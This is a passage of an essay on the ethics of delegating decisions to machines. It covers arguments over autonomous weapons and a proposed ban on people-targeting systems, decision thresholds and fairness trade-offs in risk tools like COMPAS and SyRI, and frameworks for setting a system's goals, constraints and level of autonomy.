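Skerker and colleagues propose a different foundation, which is what enemy soldiers owe each other. In peacetime, everyone has a right that others not kill them. In war, they argue, soldiers on each side give up part of that right to the soldiers on the other, so that both can defend their countries. Their argument continues:

1. People can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties, which requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
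2. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no life or projects of its own to value.
3. Soldiers therefore have not given machines permission to target them, and an enemy officer cannot pass on the permission that officers have.
4. An officer who sends a machine to kill enemy soldiers wrongs them.

Everyday permissions work the same way. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not allowed the accountant to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation to their seven-year-old daughter. The argument also explains how autonomous weapons differ from guns and missiles. A submarine officer who launches a missile may never see its victims, but still chooses the target and can feel the weight of that decision.

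The obvious objection is that a simple weapon is a tool, so the officer who uses it does the killing, while a weapon sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war may be the kind of agent to which soldiers can give permission. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. They reply that a sophisticated machine that doesn't understand the rules might still follow them better than soldiers do, because it misidentifies fewer objects and reacts faster.

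This concession weakens the objection more than it first appears to, because the objection would then apply to a careful weapon that recognises surrender but not to a crude one that fires at anything warm and upright. The crude weapon would still be unlawful for other reasons, but a theory of respect should not treat it as less objectionable than the careful one.

The argument also assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, which many philosophers deny when one side's cause is unjust. Skerker and colleagues say they mainly want to explain why killing by robot seems so repugnant, though one of the three admits that being killed by a robot seems no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

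If the argument is right, every fighter killed by the machines in the town is wronged, and so are the ten civilians. Skerker and colleagues do not say whether these wrongs outweigh the lives saved.

### Mercy and refusal

Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when they could legally shoot. The ICRC says that only humans can show mercy and compassion, and Sharkey describes scenes that a person might understand and a robot might not, such as insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles. The argument is that the law permits some killings that a decent person would refuse to carry out. Because soldiers can refuse and a machine does what its designers built it to do, replacing soldiers with machines removes a protection that the law does not provide.

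The same freedom allows soldiers to spare prisoners or murder them. Engineers can also build some restraint into a weapon, for example by programming it to hold fire when it detects a child. If cruelty is more common than mercy, people under attack may be safer facing machines than human soldiers.

Refusal matters most, however, when the order is criminal. A government that wants a massacre normally needs many people to take part, and some of them may disobey or tell others. With autonomous weapons it needs far fewer people. Simpson and Müller, who defend the weapons, acknowledge that concentrating military power in machines weakens the hope that soldiers will refuse to fight unjust wars.

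The example of the town leaves out both effects. In it, the same fighters die either way, but soldiers might have spared some of them. The machines could therefore halve the number of civilians wrongly killed and still kill more people in total. The figures also apply only to an army that is trying to obey the law.

### Fewer crimes than soldiers

Arkin bases his case for autonomous weapons on how soldiers behave. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he asks only that machines behave better than the average soldier, not that they be morally perfect. The evidence comes mainly from a 2006 US Army Surgeon General study of troops in Iraq, in which soldiers admitted war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what a war crime was.

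The argument is that armies should fight with whatever breaks the law of war least often. If machines, which feel no fear or anger, come to break it less often than soldiers do, armies should use them. Skerker and colleagues offer some support for this by distinguishing three kinds of mistake a soldier may make: taking a camera for a gun, reacting a moment too late, and weighing the moral considerations wrongly. They think machines could make far fewer mistakes of the first two kinds.

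The Iraq study measured only soldiers, so the claim about machines needs separate evidence. The roboticist Noel Sharkey also doubts that machines can make the moral judgements. He distinguishes an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. A computer might solve the easy one by working out which bomb would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard one is deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack there, and it has no agreed answer against which to score a machine or a soldier. Arkin's standard therefore works best for errors that an investigator can count, such as firing on someone who was unarmed.

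If the figures for the town are right, Arkin's argument clearly favours the machines, but the figures cover only one battle. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish this narrow view of consequences from a wider one that includes the effect on peace. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. If it attacks three such towns with machines instead of one with soldiers, it will wrongly kill thirty civilians instead of twenty.

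*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. It argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop the weapons, and that any argument against them has to outweigh those reasons. That is reasonable if the weapons would save lives overall, but this is uncertain when their wider effects are considered.

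### Risks that people already tolerate

Simpson and Müller compare armed robots with bridges and drugs instead of simply adding up lives. Engineers must make a bridge strong enough for the loads and weather that they can reasonably expect, but if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Drugs also harm some patients even when the manufacturer has met every proper standard. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level, and argue that armed robots should have one too.

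Civilians in a war zone have not agreed to this risk, and the army that attacks them does so for its own purposes. Simpson and Müller therefore ask whether the army could justify the risk to each person who bears it. They compare ways of protecting 20 million people, some of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
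| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before, and they could reasonably object. Under G, everyone gains, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that robots could work like G, because the attacking army's soldiers would escape the risk of combat and the civilians would face less danger than they would from soldiers.

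They set two conditions. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be from an all-human army, and it must be as low as technology allows. In the town, soldiers expose each civilian to an average risk of 1 in 5,000, and the machines reduce it to 1 in 10,000. That meets the first condition, but if engineers could reduce civilian deaths from ten to five, using the less accurate machines would fail the second.

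An average can also hide a policy like F. Suppose that shepherds, who carry rifles to protect against wolves, make up two of the twenty civilians soldiers would have killed, but six of the ten killed by the machines. Using the machines then halves the total number of deaths but triples the shepherds' risk. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, the army could not justify this to the shepherds.

The comparison with soldiers is also difficult because an army without robots might not attack at all. Simpson and Müller liken armed robots to a dam that might burst but makes the villagers below it less likely to drown. The river would flood without the dam, but if the army would not have attacked without robots, the civilians' original risk was close to zero and the robots only increased it. They say the worry that such weapons make war too likely is serious, and they present their conditions as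 necessary rather than sufficient.

Their practical examples are also narrower than their slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", because none involves a machine that searches for people on foot. They mention combat in the air and underwater, robots that recognise armoured vehicles by heat and shape, and robots that attack pick-up trucks fitted with guns.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), sent to the parties to the UN weapons convention in August, proposes banning the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. A separate clause would limit the remaining weapons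 to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out attacks on a civilian bus that is carrying troops, because the bus may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

The paper gives three reasons for the ban. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might start to use them. The weapons might also spread to armed groups and criminals, or to states that would misuse them.

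All three reasons concern risk, and none depends on a theory of dignity. The ICRC's legal argument would still hold if machines killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, because the law does not compare an attack with what other soldiers might have done. As the ICRC reads it, the law requires a commander to make sure that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful.

Support for the ban is older than the August paper. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for one, and JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called for it this August. But the draft before the convention's parties did not include it. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported adding it but said that this could wait for treaty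 negotiations. According to the ICRC (2026), the parties failed in November to agree on a clear mandate to begin those negotiations. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for the ban on 3 December.

Opponents of the ban can say that it draws the line in an odd place, since a weapon could sink a ship with two hundred sailors aboard but could not shoot a lone sniper in an empty valley. The ICRC answers that people's legal status can change very quickly. A sniper who drops the rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, while a warship remains a military object. This justifies treating people as targets that are harder to judge, but it does little to protect the sailors, and anyone who opposes the weapons on grounds of dignity should worry about them too.

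A ban would also exclude a machine that had proved better than soldiers at recognising surrender. Simpson and Müller would instead have public authorities set a tolerance level, test each design and license only those that met it. Licensing could work in a country with honest regulators, but it would do less to stop other states and armed groups from copying the weapon and skipping the tests.

States prohibited blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, but they only restricted landmines at first and banned anti-personnel mines later. Simpson and Müller themselves note that a country can give up a future advantage more easily than one it already relies on.

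In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted. He also finds the claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than some critics maintain, but still strong enough to demand a prohibition. The risks of error, spread and unquestioning obedience seem a firmer basis for a ban than that claim. States could also relax a precautionary ban if the evidence improved, whereas no test result would answer an objection based on dignity.

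### Police use of force

Police officers work under stricter rules than soldiers, who may generally shoot enemy fighters even when they are not threatening anyone. Human rights law, as the ICRC summarises it, lets police use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 interprets the right to life similarly. An officer therefore has to judge what the person is doing now, and whether talking, waiting or stepping back would be enough. A target profile describes a type of person or object, so a match cannot settle either question.

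The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity". That wording seems too broad, because it would cover a robot that an officer steers and fires by remote control. The objection is stronger when the machine, rather than a person, decides whether to use force.

The argument from respect between soldiers takes a different form in policing. Skerker and colleagues say that people in a just society allow police to arrest, detain and question them, as long as officers act competently and follow due process. A suspect has not accepted the role of a combatant, and this arrangement does not give the police a soldier's freedom to kill.

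Arkin's comparison also changes in policing, because officers often shoot out of fear for their own lives and a robot has no life to defend. It can wait, block a doorway or let the suspect fire first. If a city's officers wrongly killed twenty people over several years and armed robots would kill ten, unarmed robots might reduce the number further. Simpson and Müller's requirement to make the risk as low as technology allows would then favour leaving the robots unarmed.

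A treaty about armed conflict might not apply to the police. Limits on how armies use autonomous weapons in attacks would not stop a police force from buying them, which is one reason it matters that the ICRC's proposal covers development as well as use. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to refer explicitly to human rights law.

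## Choosing the goals and limits a system must respect

When people let a machine take part in a decision, they have to state the machine's purpose and what it may never do. A welfare agency that asks for software to "reduce fraud" has stated neither. If the agency judges the program by how many payments it stops, the program could meet its target by cutting off honest families. A better purpose would be to find claims that are probably mistaken or false, so that a caseworker can check them.

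The agency can then list the goals it is willing to trade against each other. Checking more claims uncovers more fraud, but it takes more staff time and puts more innocent families through an investigation. Officials can weigh these goals and change the weights when the budget changes. Other requirements, which philosophers call constraints, should not be traded away. For instance, the agency might decide that the program must never stop a payment by itself or use a family's ethnic origin, however much money that would save.

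In the law of war, distinction is a constraint, while proportionality allows a trade-off. If a drone's designers programmed both as trade-offs, the drone could deliberately attack a civilian whenever the expected gain was high enough.

A constraint also has to limit what the system itself does. A program designed to minimise total torture in the world might recommend torturing one prisoner to stop a rival group from torturing two.

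### Why a very high cost is not a constraint

Software cannot protect a right absolutely by treating a violation as a large penalty, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty. Engineers may still take this approach, since most software chooses by adding up scores. Suppose a program ranks plans for questioning a prisoner. A plan gains one point for each life it is expected to save and loses 1,000 points if it involves torture. The program will recommend torture once it predicts that more than 1,000 lives will be saved. Raising the penalty to a million points only raises that threshold, and anyone who wants a particular answer can inflate the prediction. The penalty also shrinks with probability. A plan with a 1% chance of leading to torture loses only ten points, so saving eleven lives is enough to outweigh the penalty.

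An infinite penalty fails in the opposite way, because any chance of an infinite loss, however small, is an infinite expected loss. Whether the prisoner is moved to another jail or kept in the present one, there is a tiny risk that a guard will use torture. Every plan then scores minus infinity, so the program cannot rank a careful plan above a brutal one. Beckstead and Thomas describe the same problem with gains in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They call a theory "infinity-obsessed" if it ranks a tiny chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite payoff.

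A constraint instead removes the plans that involve torture before the program compares the rest. Someone still has to decide how likely torture must be to exclude a plan. Under European human rights law, the threshold for deportation is a real risk of torture in the receiving country. A state may not deport anyone who faces that risk, and it may not weigh the risk against the danger the person poses.

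Cut-offs like this can let harm accumulate. If the limit is 1%, every transfer with a 0.8% risk of torture is allowed, but after a thousand such transfers about eight people will probably have been tortured. Designers can apply the limit to the whole series of transfers, though they must then decide which transfers belong to it. This weakness is no reason to go back to weighing the risk of torture against benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes cause trouble for moral theories with and without constraints.

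### When a right may be limited

A government that limits a right which is not absolute, such as privacy, has to justify the limit in steps:

1. **Legal basis:** does a law that people can find and understand permit the measure?
2. **Legitimate aim:** does the measure serve a purpose that justifies limiting this right?
3. **Suitability:** can the measure help to achieve that aim?
4. **Necessity:** would a less intrusive measure do as well?
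5. **Proportionality:** is the benefit worth the harm to the people affected?

The order matters because a measure has to pass every step. A system with no basis in law is unlawful, however effective it is.

The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") shows how the test works. Several public agencies would jointly ask to use it, usually on one neighbourhood. A processing body linked their records, replaced names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. Each warning sign scored points, and a total above a cut-off produced a potential hit. Government analysts then decided whom to report as worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

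Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation took the state to court. The Hague District Court's ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), left the first step undecided because the legislation failed in any case. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. On suitability, the claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove effectiveness in advance. The claimants proposed stricter checks on new applications as an alternative. The court found too little evidence that these would make SyRI unnecessary, given that the state estimated welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and one billion euros.

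The court found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance between its benefits and the invasion of privacy. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that they left out. The state kept the risk model and its warning signs secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but gave the judges no way to check this. People named in a report could hardly defend themselves against it. The agencies had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and nobody could check whether the model singled people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. Analysts did look for false hits, but their method was also secret. No independent body reviewed any project as a whole before it began.

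The court therefore declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it accepted that agencies may use risk profiles in principle. A system with published warning signs, less data and an independent review beforehand might pass. However, the court's test of suitability was lenient, since a program that caught nobody could have passed it. An agency setting its own limits should ask for evidence that the program works before collecting anyone's data.

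### An error threshold is a moral choice

Any cut-off, whether secret like SyRI's or published, reflects a view of how bad each kind of mistake is, so choosing one is not a purely technical matter. For example, a judge must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. The probability that the defendant will commit a violent crime if released is *p*. C1 measures how bad it is to detain someone who would have harmed nobody, and C2 measures how bad it is to release someone who goes on to attack a person.

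The expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*) × C1, and the expected cost of release is *p* × C2. Detention has the lower expected cost when

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If wrongful detention is ten times as bad as wrongful release, a person should be detained only when the probability that releasing them would be a mistake exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Better software can improve the estimate of this probability, but it cannot determine how bad each mistake is.

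Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives the same threshold for criminal trials. In one illustration, every three years in prison add a unit of severity, so a 30-year sentence for murder makes a false conviction ten times worse than a false acquittal. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule in medicine to decide whether a donated kidney should follow the normal order of allocation. Across the seven cost ratios the paper tests, the threshold for keeping a kidney in the normal order ranges from 10% to 91%.

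The formula tacitly assumes that the two correct outcomes are equally good. Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that without this assumption, C1 becomes the difference in value between rightly releasing and wrongly detaining someone, and C2 the difference between rightly detaining and wrongly releasing them. One legal scholar gave a true conviction a value of 1, a true acquittal 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. The threshold is then 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable values give anything from 55% to 95%, even though all of them make a false conviction ten times worse than a false acquittal. Günther replies that justice is fully done in both correct outcomes, so neither should count as better. That is plausible for punishment, but less so for preventive detention, where even a correct decision to detain takes away someone's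 liberty for something they haven't done.

People also disagree widely about the ratio. Jellema cites a survey about restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed, while the typical doctor thought one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary uses. In the simple formula, the patients' answer gives a threshold of over 99% and the doctors' gives 12.5%. Developers can choose a ratio without anyone noticing. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" from the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which predicts reoffending, would not know that its designers treated underestimating a risk as a more serious error than overestimating it.

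*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that the same threshold can produce any ratio of mistakes, depending on how well the court tells people apart and how many of them are guilty. A court that uses a 91% threshold won't necessarily release ten people wrongly for each one it wrongly detains. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 95% chance of committing a violent crime and 900 each have a 1% chance. If the court detains the first group and releases the rest, it will wrongly detain about five people and wrongly release about nine.

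Real tools seldom come near 95%. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) considers US defendants awaiting trial, 2–5% of whom are typically rearrested for a violent felony. If the rate is 3%, a tool must be at least 32 times as likely to flag someone who will be rearrested as someone who won't for half its flags to be correct. For existing tools, that figure seems to be between two and six. Even at six, only about 16% of flags would be correct, so a court that detained everyone flagged would lock up roughly six people to prevent one violent offence. Reaching 91% would require a figure above 300. The same limit applies to a judge's unaided prediction, so removing the software would not solve the problem. A court that takes the ten-to-one ratio seriously could rarely detain anyone on such a prediction alone.

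The formula is also not morally neutral. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that a decision-maker may be averse to risk, give extra weight to people who are badly off, or care about what people deserve. Any of these can change the threshold. And the formula applies only where trade-offs are allowed. If the law forbids a kind of detention, no probability makes it permissible.

### Equal treatment has competing meanings

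Most people would also require a system to treat groups equally, but the dispute over COMPAS showed that equal treatment can mean incompatible things. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk score was about as likely to be correct for either group, and the data supported both claims.

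Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this is possible with an equation that connects four quantities:

- **Base rate (*p*):** the share of a group who reoffend.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flags that are correct.
- **False-negative rate (FNR):** the share of people who reoffend whom the tool missed.
- **False-positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged anyway.

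The equation is

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from arithmetic. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and that in both groups 80% of the people flagged are true cases and 20% of true cases are missed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
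| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

One flag in five is wrong in both groups, but a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to be flagged. Group A has more true cases, so the tool flags more people in it, both rightly and wrongly. The wrong flags are also spread over fewer harmless people. In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

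The equation proves that when base rates differ, no tool, however well engineered, can equalise all three of the other quantities unless every flag is correct. An agency therefore has to choose which to equalise. It could lower Group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of flags correct, but the tool would then catch only 100 of the group's 500 true cases instead of 400.

The equation leaves open which inequality to accept, and the choice should depend on what a flag does to people. If a flag leads to detention, harmless people who are flagged lose their liberty, which is a reason to compare false-positive rates. When agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, as some do, the people the tool misses have the stronger complaint. But *Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. Equalising them would generally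 require different cut-offs for the two groups, so two people with the same risk could be treated differently because of their race. That objection is strong if the scores measure risk equally well for everyone.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that recidivism data record who was arrested again, and that nobody has reliable figures on who committed crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its recorded base rate will rise even if its residents offend no more often. A prediction that someone will reoffend may then be counted as correct when it predicted police attention rather than crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also find that models like COMPAS increase the racial bias already in the data, and argue that correcting for it need not make predictions of actual crime less accurate. They are right that a model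 that becomes less accurate at predicting arrests has not necessarily become worse at predicting crime. However, the lack of data on offending also makes it hard to prove that a corrected model predicts crime better.

Heavy policing can make the flags less reliable. Pollanen models two groups with the same true rate of violence, but harmless people in the more heavily policed group have more arrests and other recorded "risk factors". In one illustration, the share of flags that are correct in that group is one-sixth of the share in the other. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that violent people in both groups have similar records, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. An agency should therefore find out what its data record before choosing a fairness measure.

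### Where the values should come from

Someone has to set the constraints, decide how to weigh one kind of error against another, and choose a fairness measure. Human rights law is the obvious place to start because it is public, many states have accepted it, and a court can enforce it, as the SyRI case showed. The main objection is that it leaves too much open. The European Convention on Human Rights required the Hague court to look for a fair balance, but it contains no rule for weighing false fraud flags against missed fraud and no formula for equal treatment. Legislatures can also be slow, and what is legal is sometimes unjust.

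A moral theory could fill these gaps, but thoughtful people disagree about which theory is true. Utilitarians would choose whatever cost ratio produced the most wellbeing overall. Followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant would forbid treating a person merely as a means, which resembles the dignity argument against autonomous weapons. A family that loses its benefits because of a theory it rejects can fairly ask what entitled the agency to impose that theory. Software makes the problem worse because one designer's choice may apply to millions of people.

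The philosopher Iason Gabriel therefore argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the main challenge is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true ones. One way to look for fair principles is to consider what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, a thought experiment John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". Someone who might turn out to be either a crime victim or a wrongly detained defendant has a reason to take both mistaken releases and mistaken detentions seriously.

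*A matter of principle?* (2025), by Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling, criticises the view that AI should simply follow human intentions or be "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel and Keeling argue that these standards give too little guidance when several parties are involved and neglect the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They would instead derive the principles from fair processes. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel adds that some AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest impartial deliberation as a way to find suitable principles.

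The main objection is that people who disagree about morality may also disagree about what is fair, or may agree only on principles too vague to use. Nearly everyone opposes arbitrary detention, but that does not settle whether the threshold should be 50% or 91%. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three methods that developers use now: crowdsourcing, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written list of principles. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree, none of these gives a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy.

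These positions are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Rights law can supply the constraints and the steps of justification, and moral theories can help identify a bad law or a carelessly chosen ratio for weighing one kind of mistake against another. The remaining numbers need to be set by a fair procedure, which can include votes and surveys. The former patients and the doctors in the survey on restraints will probably never agree on a ratio, but both groups could accept a hospital's threshold if the hospital had heard them both, published the number with its reasons, and had to reconsider it when the mistakes fell mostly on one side.

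## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

After setting a system's goals and limits, people still have to decide how much it may do within them without human approval. The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are too coarse for this, because "in the loop" describes both a caseworker who chooses among ten options from a program and one who approves the program's only suggestion.

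### Scales of autonomy

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea vehicles that people control from a distance, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the form that later researchers usually cite, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
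5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to the people affected, because it changes what happens when nobody responds. If the caseworker is off sick, a family's payments continue under a level 5 program but stop under a level 6 program.

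In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions, each with its own degree of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A single score for the whole system is therefore misleading. Suppose a drone finds and identifies vehicles by itself, suggests one target and leaves the firing to its operator. It might score 10, 10, 4 and 1 on the four functions. A second drone that gives its operator a few seconds to veto at every stage would score 6 throughout. The averages are almost equal, but only the second drone can fire while its operator is looking away. The first drone's low score for acting can still be falsely reassuring, because its software determines which vehicles the operator sees.

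*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale for AI agents, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In its example, an agent researches the economic effects of generative AI. An operator plans the research and asks the agent for summaries, while an observer can do little except stop the agent in an emergency. The model and its tools are the same at every level, so the amount of autonomy is a design choice. The paper also separates autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator may safely run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may need to ask before each step.

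In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. Similarly, a junior employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval. Yet according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. Even when an agent scores highly on these tests, an agency still has to decide what the agent may do.

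### A procedure for choosing

Zheng and colleagues, who all work for ExxonMobil, use five levels of autonomy. They first assess an agent's capability, which determines the highest level it can be given. They then lower the level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the lowest three levels, where people either do the work themselves or supervise it.

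Working downwards suits a company's data systems, but it makes the most autonomy that the machine can handle the starting point. For decisions about life and rights, it is safer to start low and require a reason for each step up:

1. List each action separately, since approving a payment and stopping one are different decisions.
2. For each action, separate gathering, analysing, deciding and acting.
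3. Find the highest level at which testers have shown that the machine works in the intended setting.
4. Start from the lowest level and move up only as far as the considerations below justify.
5. Write down the evidence for the grant, where it applies and what will end it.

The greater the **severity** of a possible mistake, the more evidence is needed before granting autonomy. Failing to act can also be a severe mistake, so both kinds of error count, weighted by the same ratio of harms that sets a decision threshold.

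**Reversibility** is a reason to grant more autonomy, provided that someone will notice mistakes in time to reverse them. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that edits software, where programmers can restore the old version, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. Many decisions lie in between. A welfare agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

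**Time to react** is a reason for more autonomy when it is too short for a person to do anything useful. When there are hours or days to spare, speed is no reason to remove the person. A short time limit doesn't make a dangerous system acceptable. If a mistake would be grave and nobody could intervene, it may be better to use the system only in a much narrower setting, or not at all.

**Predictability** pushes towards autonomy, because test results carry over to a setting only if it resembles the tests.

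**People's record without the machine** can support granting more autonomy or less, and it must be measured in the same setting as the machine's. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reports that human drivers have 0.10 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A driverless car with a rate of 0.2 would therefore be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. People working with a machine's advice may also do better than either alone, although human reviewers make errors of their own.

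**The affected person's chance to object** is a reason to grant a machine more autonomy if the person can object before the harm occurs, to someone who can change the result. For example, a driver can contest a speed camera's fine before paying it, whereas a person targeted by a missile has no such chance.

These considerations lead to different answers in three cases:

| | Ship's missile defence | Arrest | Stopping a benefit |
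|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Sailors die if it fails, and airline passengers could die if it misidentifies an aircraft | Loss of liberty, sometimes injury | Loss of income, possibly of a home |
| **Reversibility** | None | The police can release the person but cannot give back the time | Good if repayment is quick |
| **Time to react** | Seconds | Usually minutes or days | Weeks |
| **Setting** | Fairly predictable on the open sea | Unpredictable | Standard records, varied lives |
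| **People alone** | Often too slow | Mixed, and hard to measure | Mixed, but an audit can measure it |
| **Chance to object** | None | Mostly afterwards | Beforehand, if the agency gives notice |
| **Reasonable grant** | The system fires, and a person supervises | Software informs, and an officer decides | Software flags, and a caseworker decides |

Autonomy is justified for the missile defence system because there is little time to decide and the setting is predictable. Near a busy airport, there would be just as little time, but the setting would be less predictable and the case for autonomy much weaker. An officer making an arrest usually has time to think, and the person's behaviour may matter more than anything in a database.

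The benefits case shows why it helps to list actions separately. The agency could let software approve straightforward claims by itself, since a wrong approval costs some money and a quick one helps a family pay its rent. A caseworker would have to make any decision to stop a payment. The agency would still have to check who gets the quick approvals, because a program that handles only conventional households well would leave everyone else waiting.

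### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agency wants to let the software stop payments after all, and decides that it may wrongly stop no more than 1 in 10,000. Testers run it on *n* independent cases and find no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

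*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, they need about 47,000 in total. A test of 50 cases with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

The trials have to be independent and resemble real use, so running the same ten families' files 3,000 times each would not count as 30,000 trials. If engineers change the software substantially, the earlier trials tested a program the agency no longer uses. A low error rate can still harm many people, since 1 mistake in 10,000 decisions means 500 in five million.

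When disasters are rare, the amount of testing needed becomes unmanageable. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

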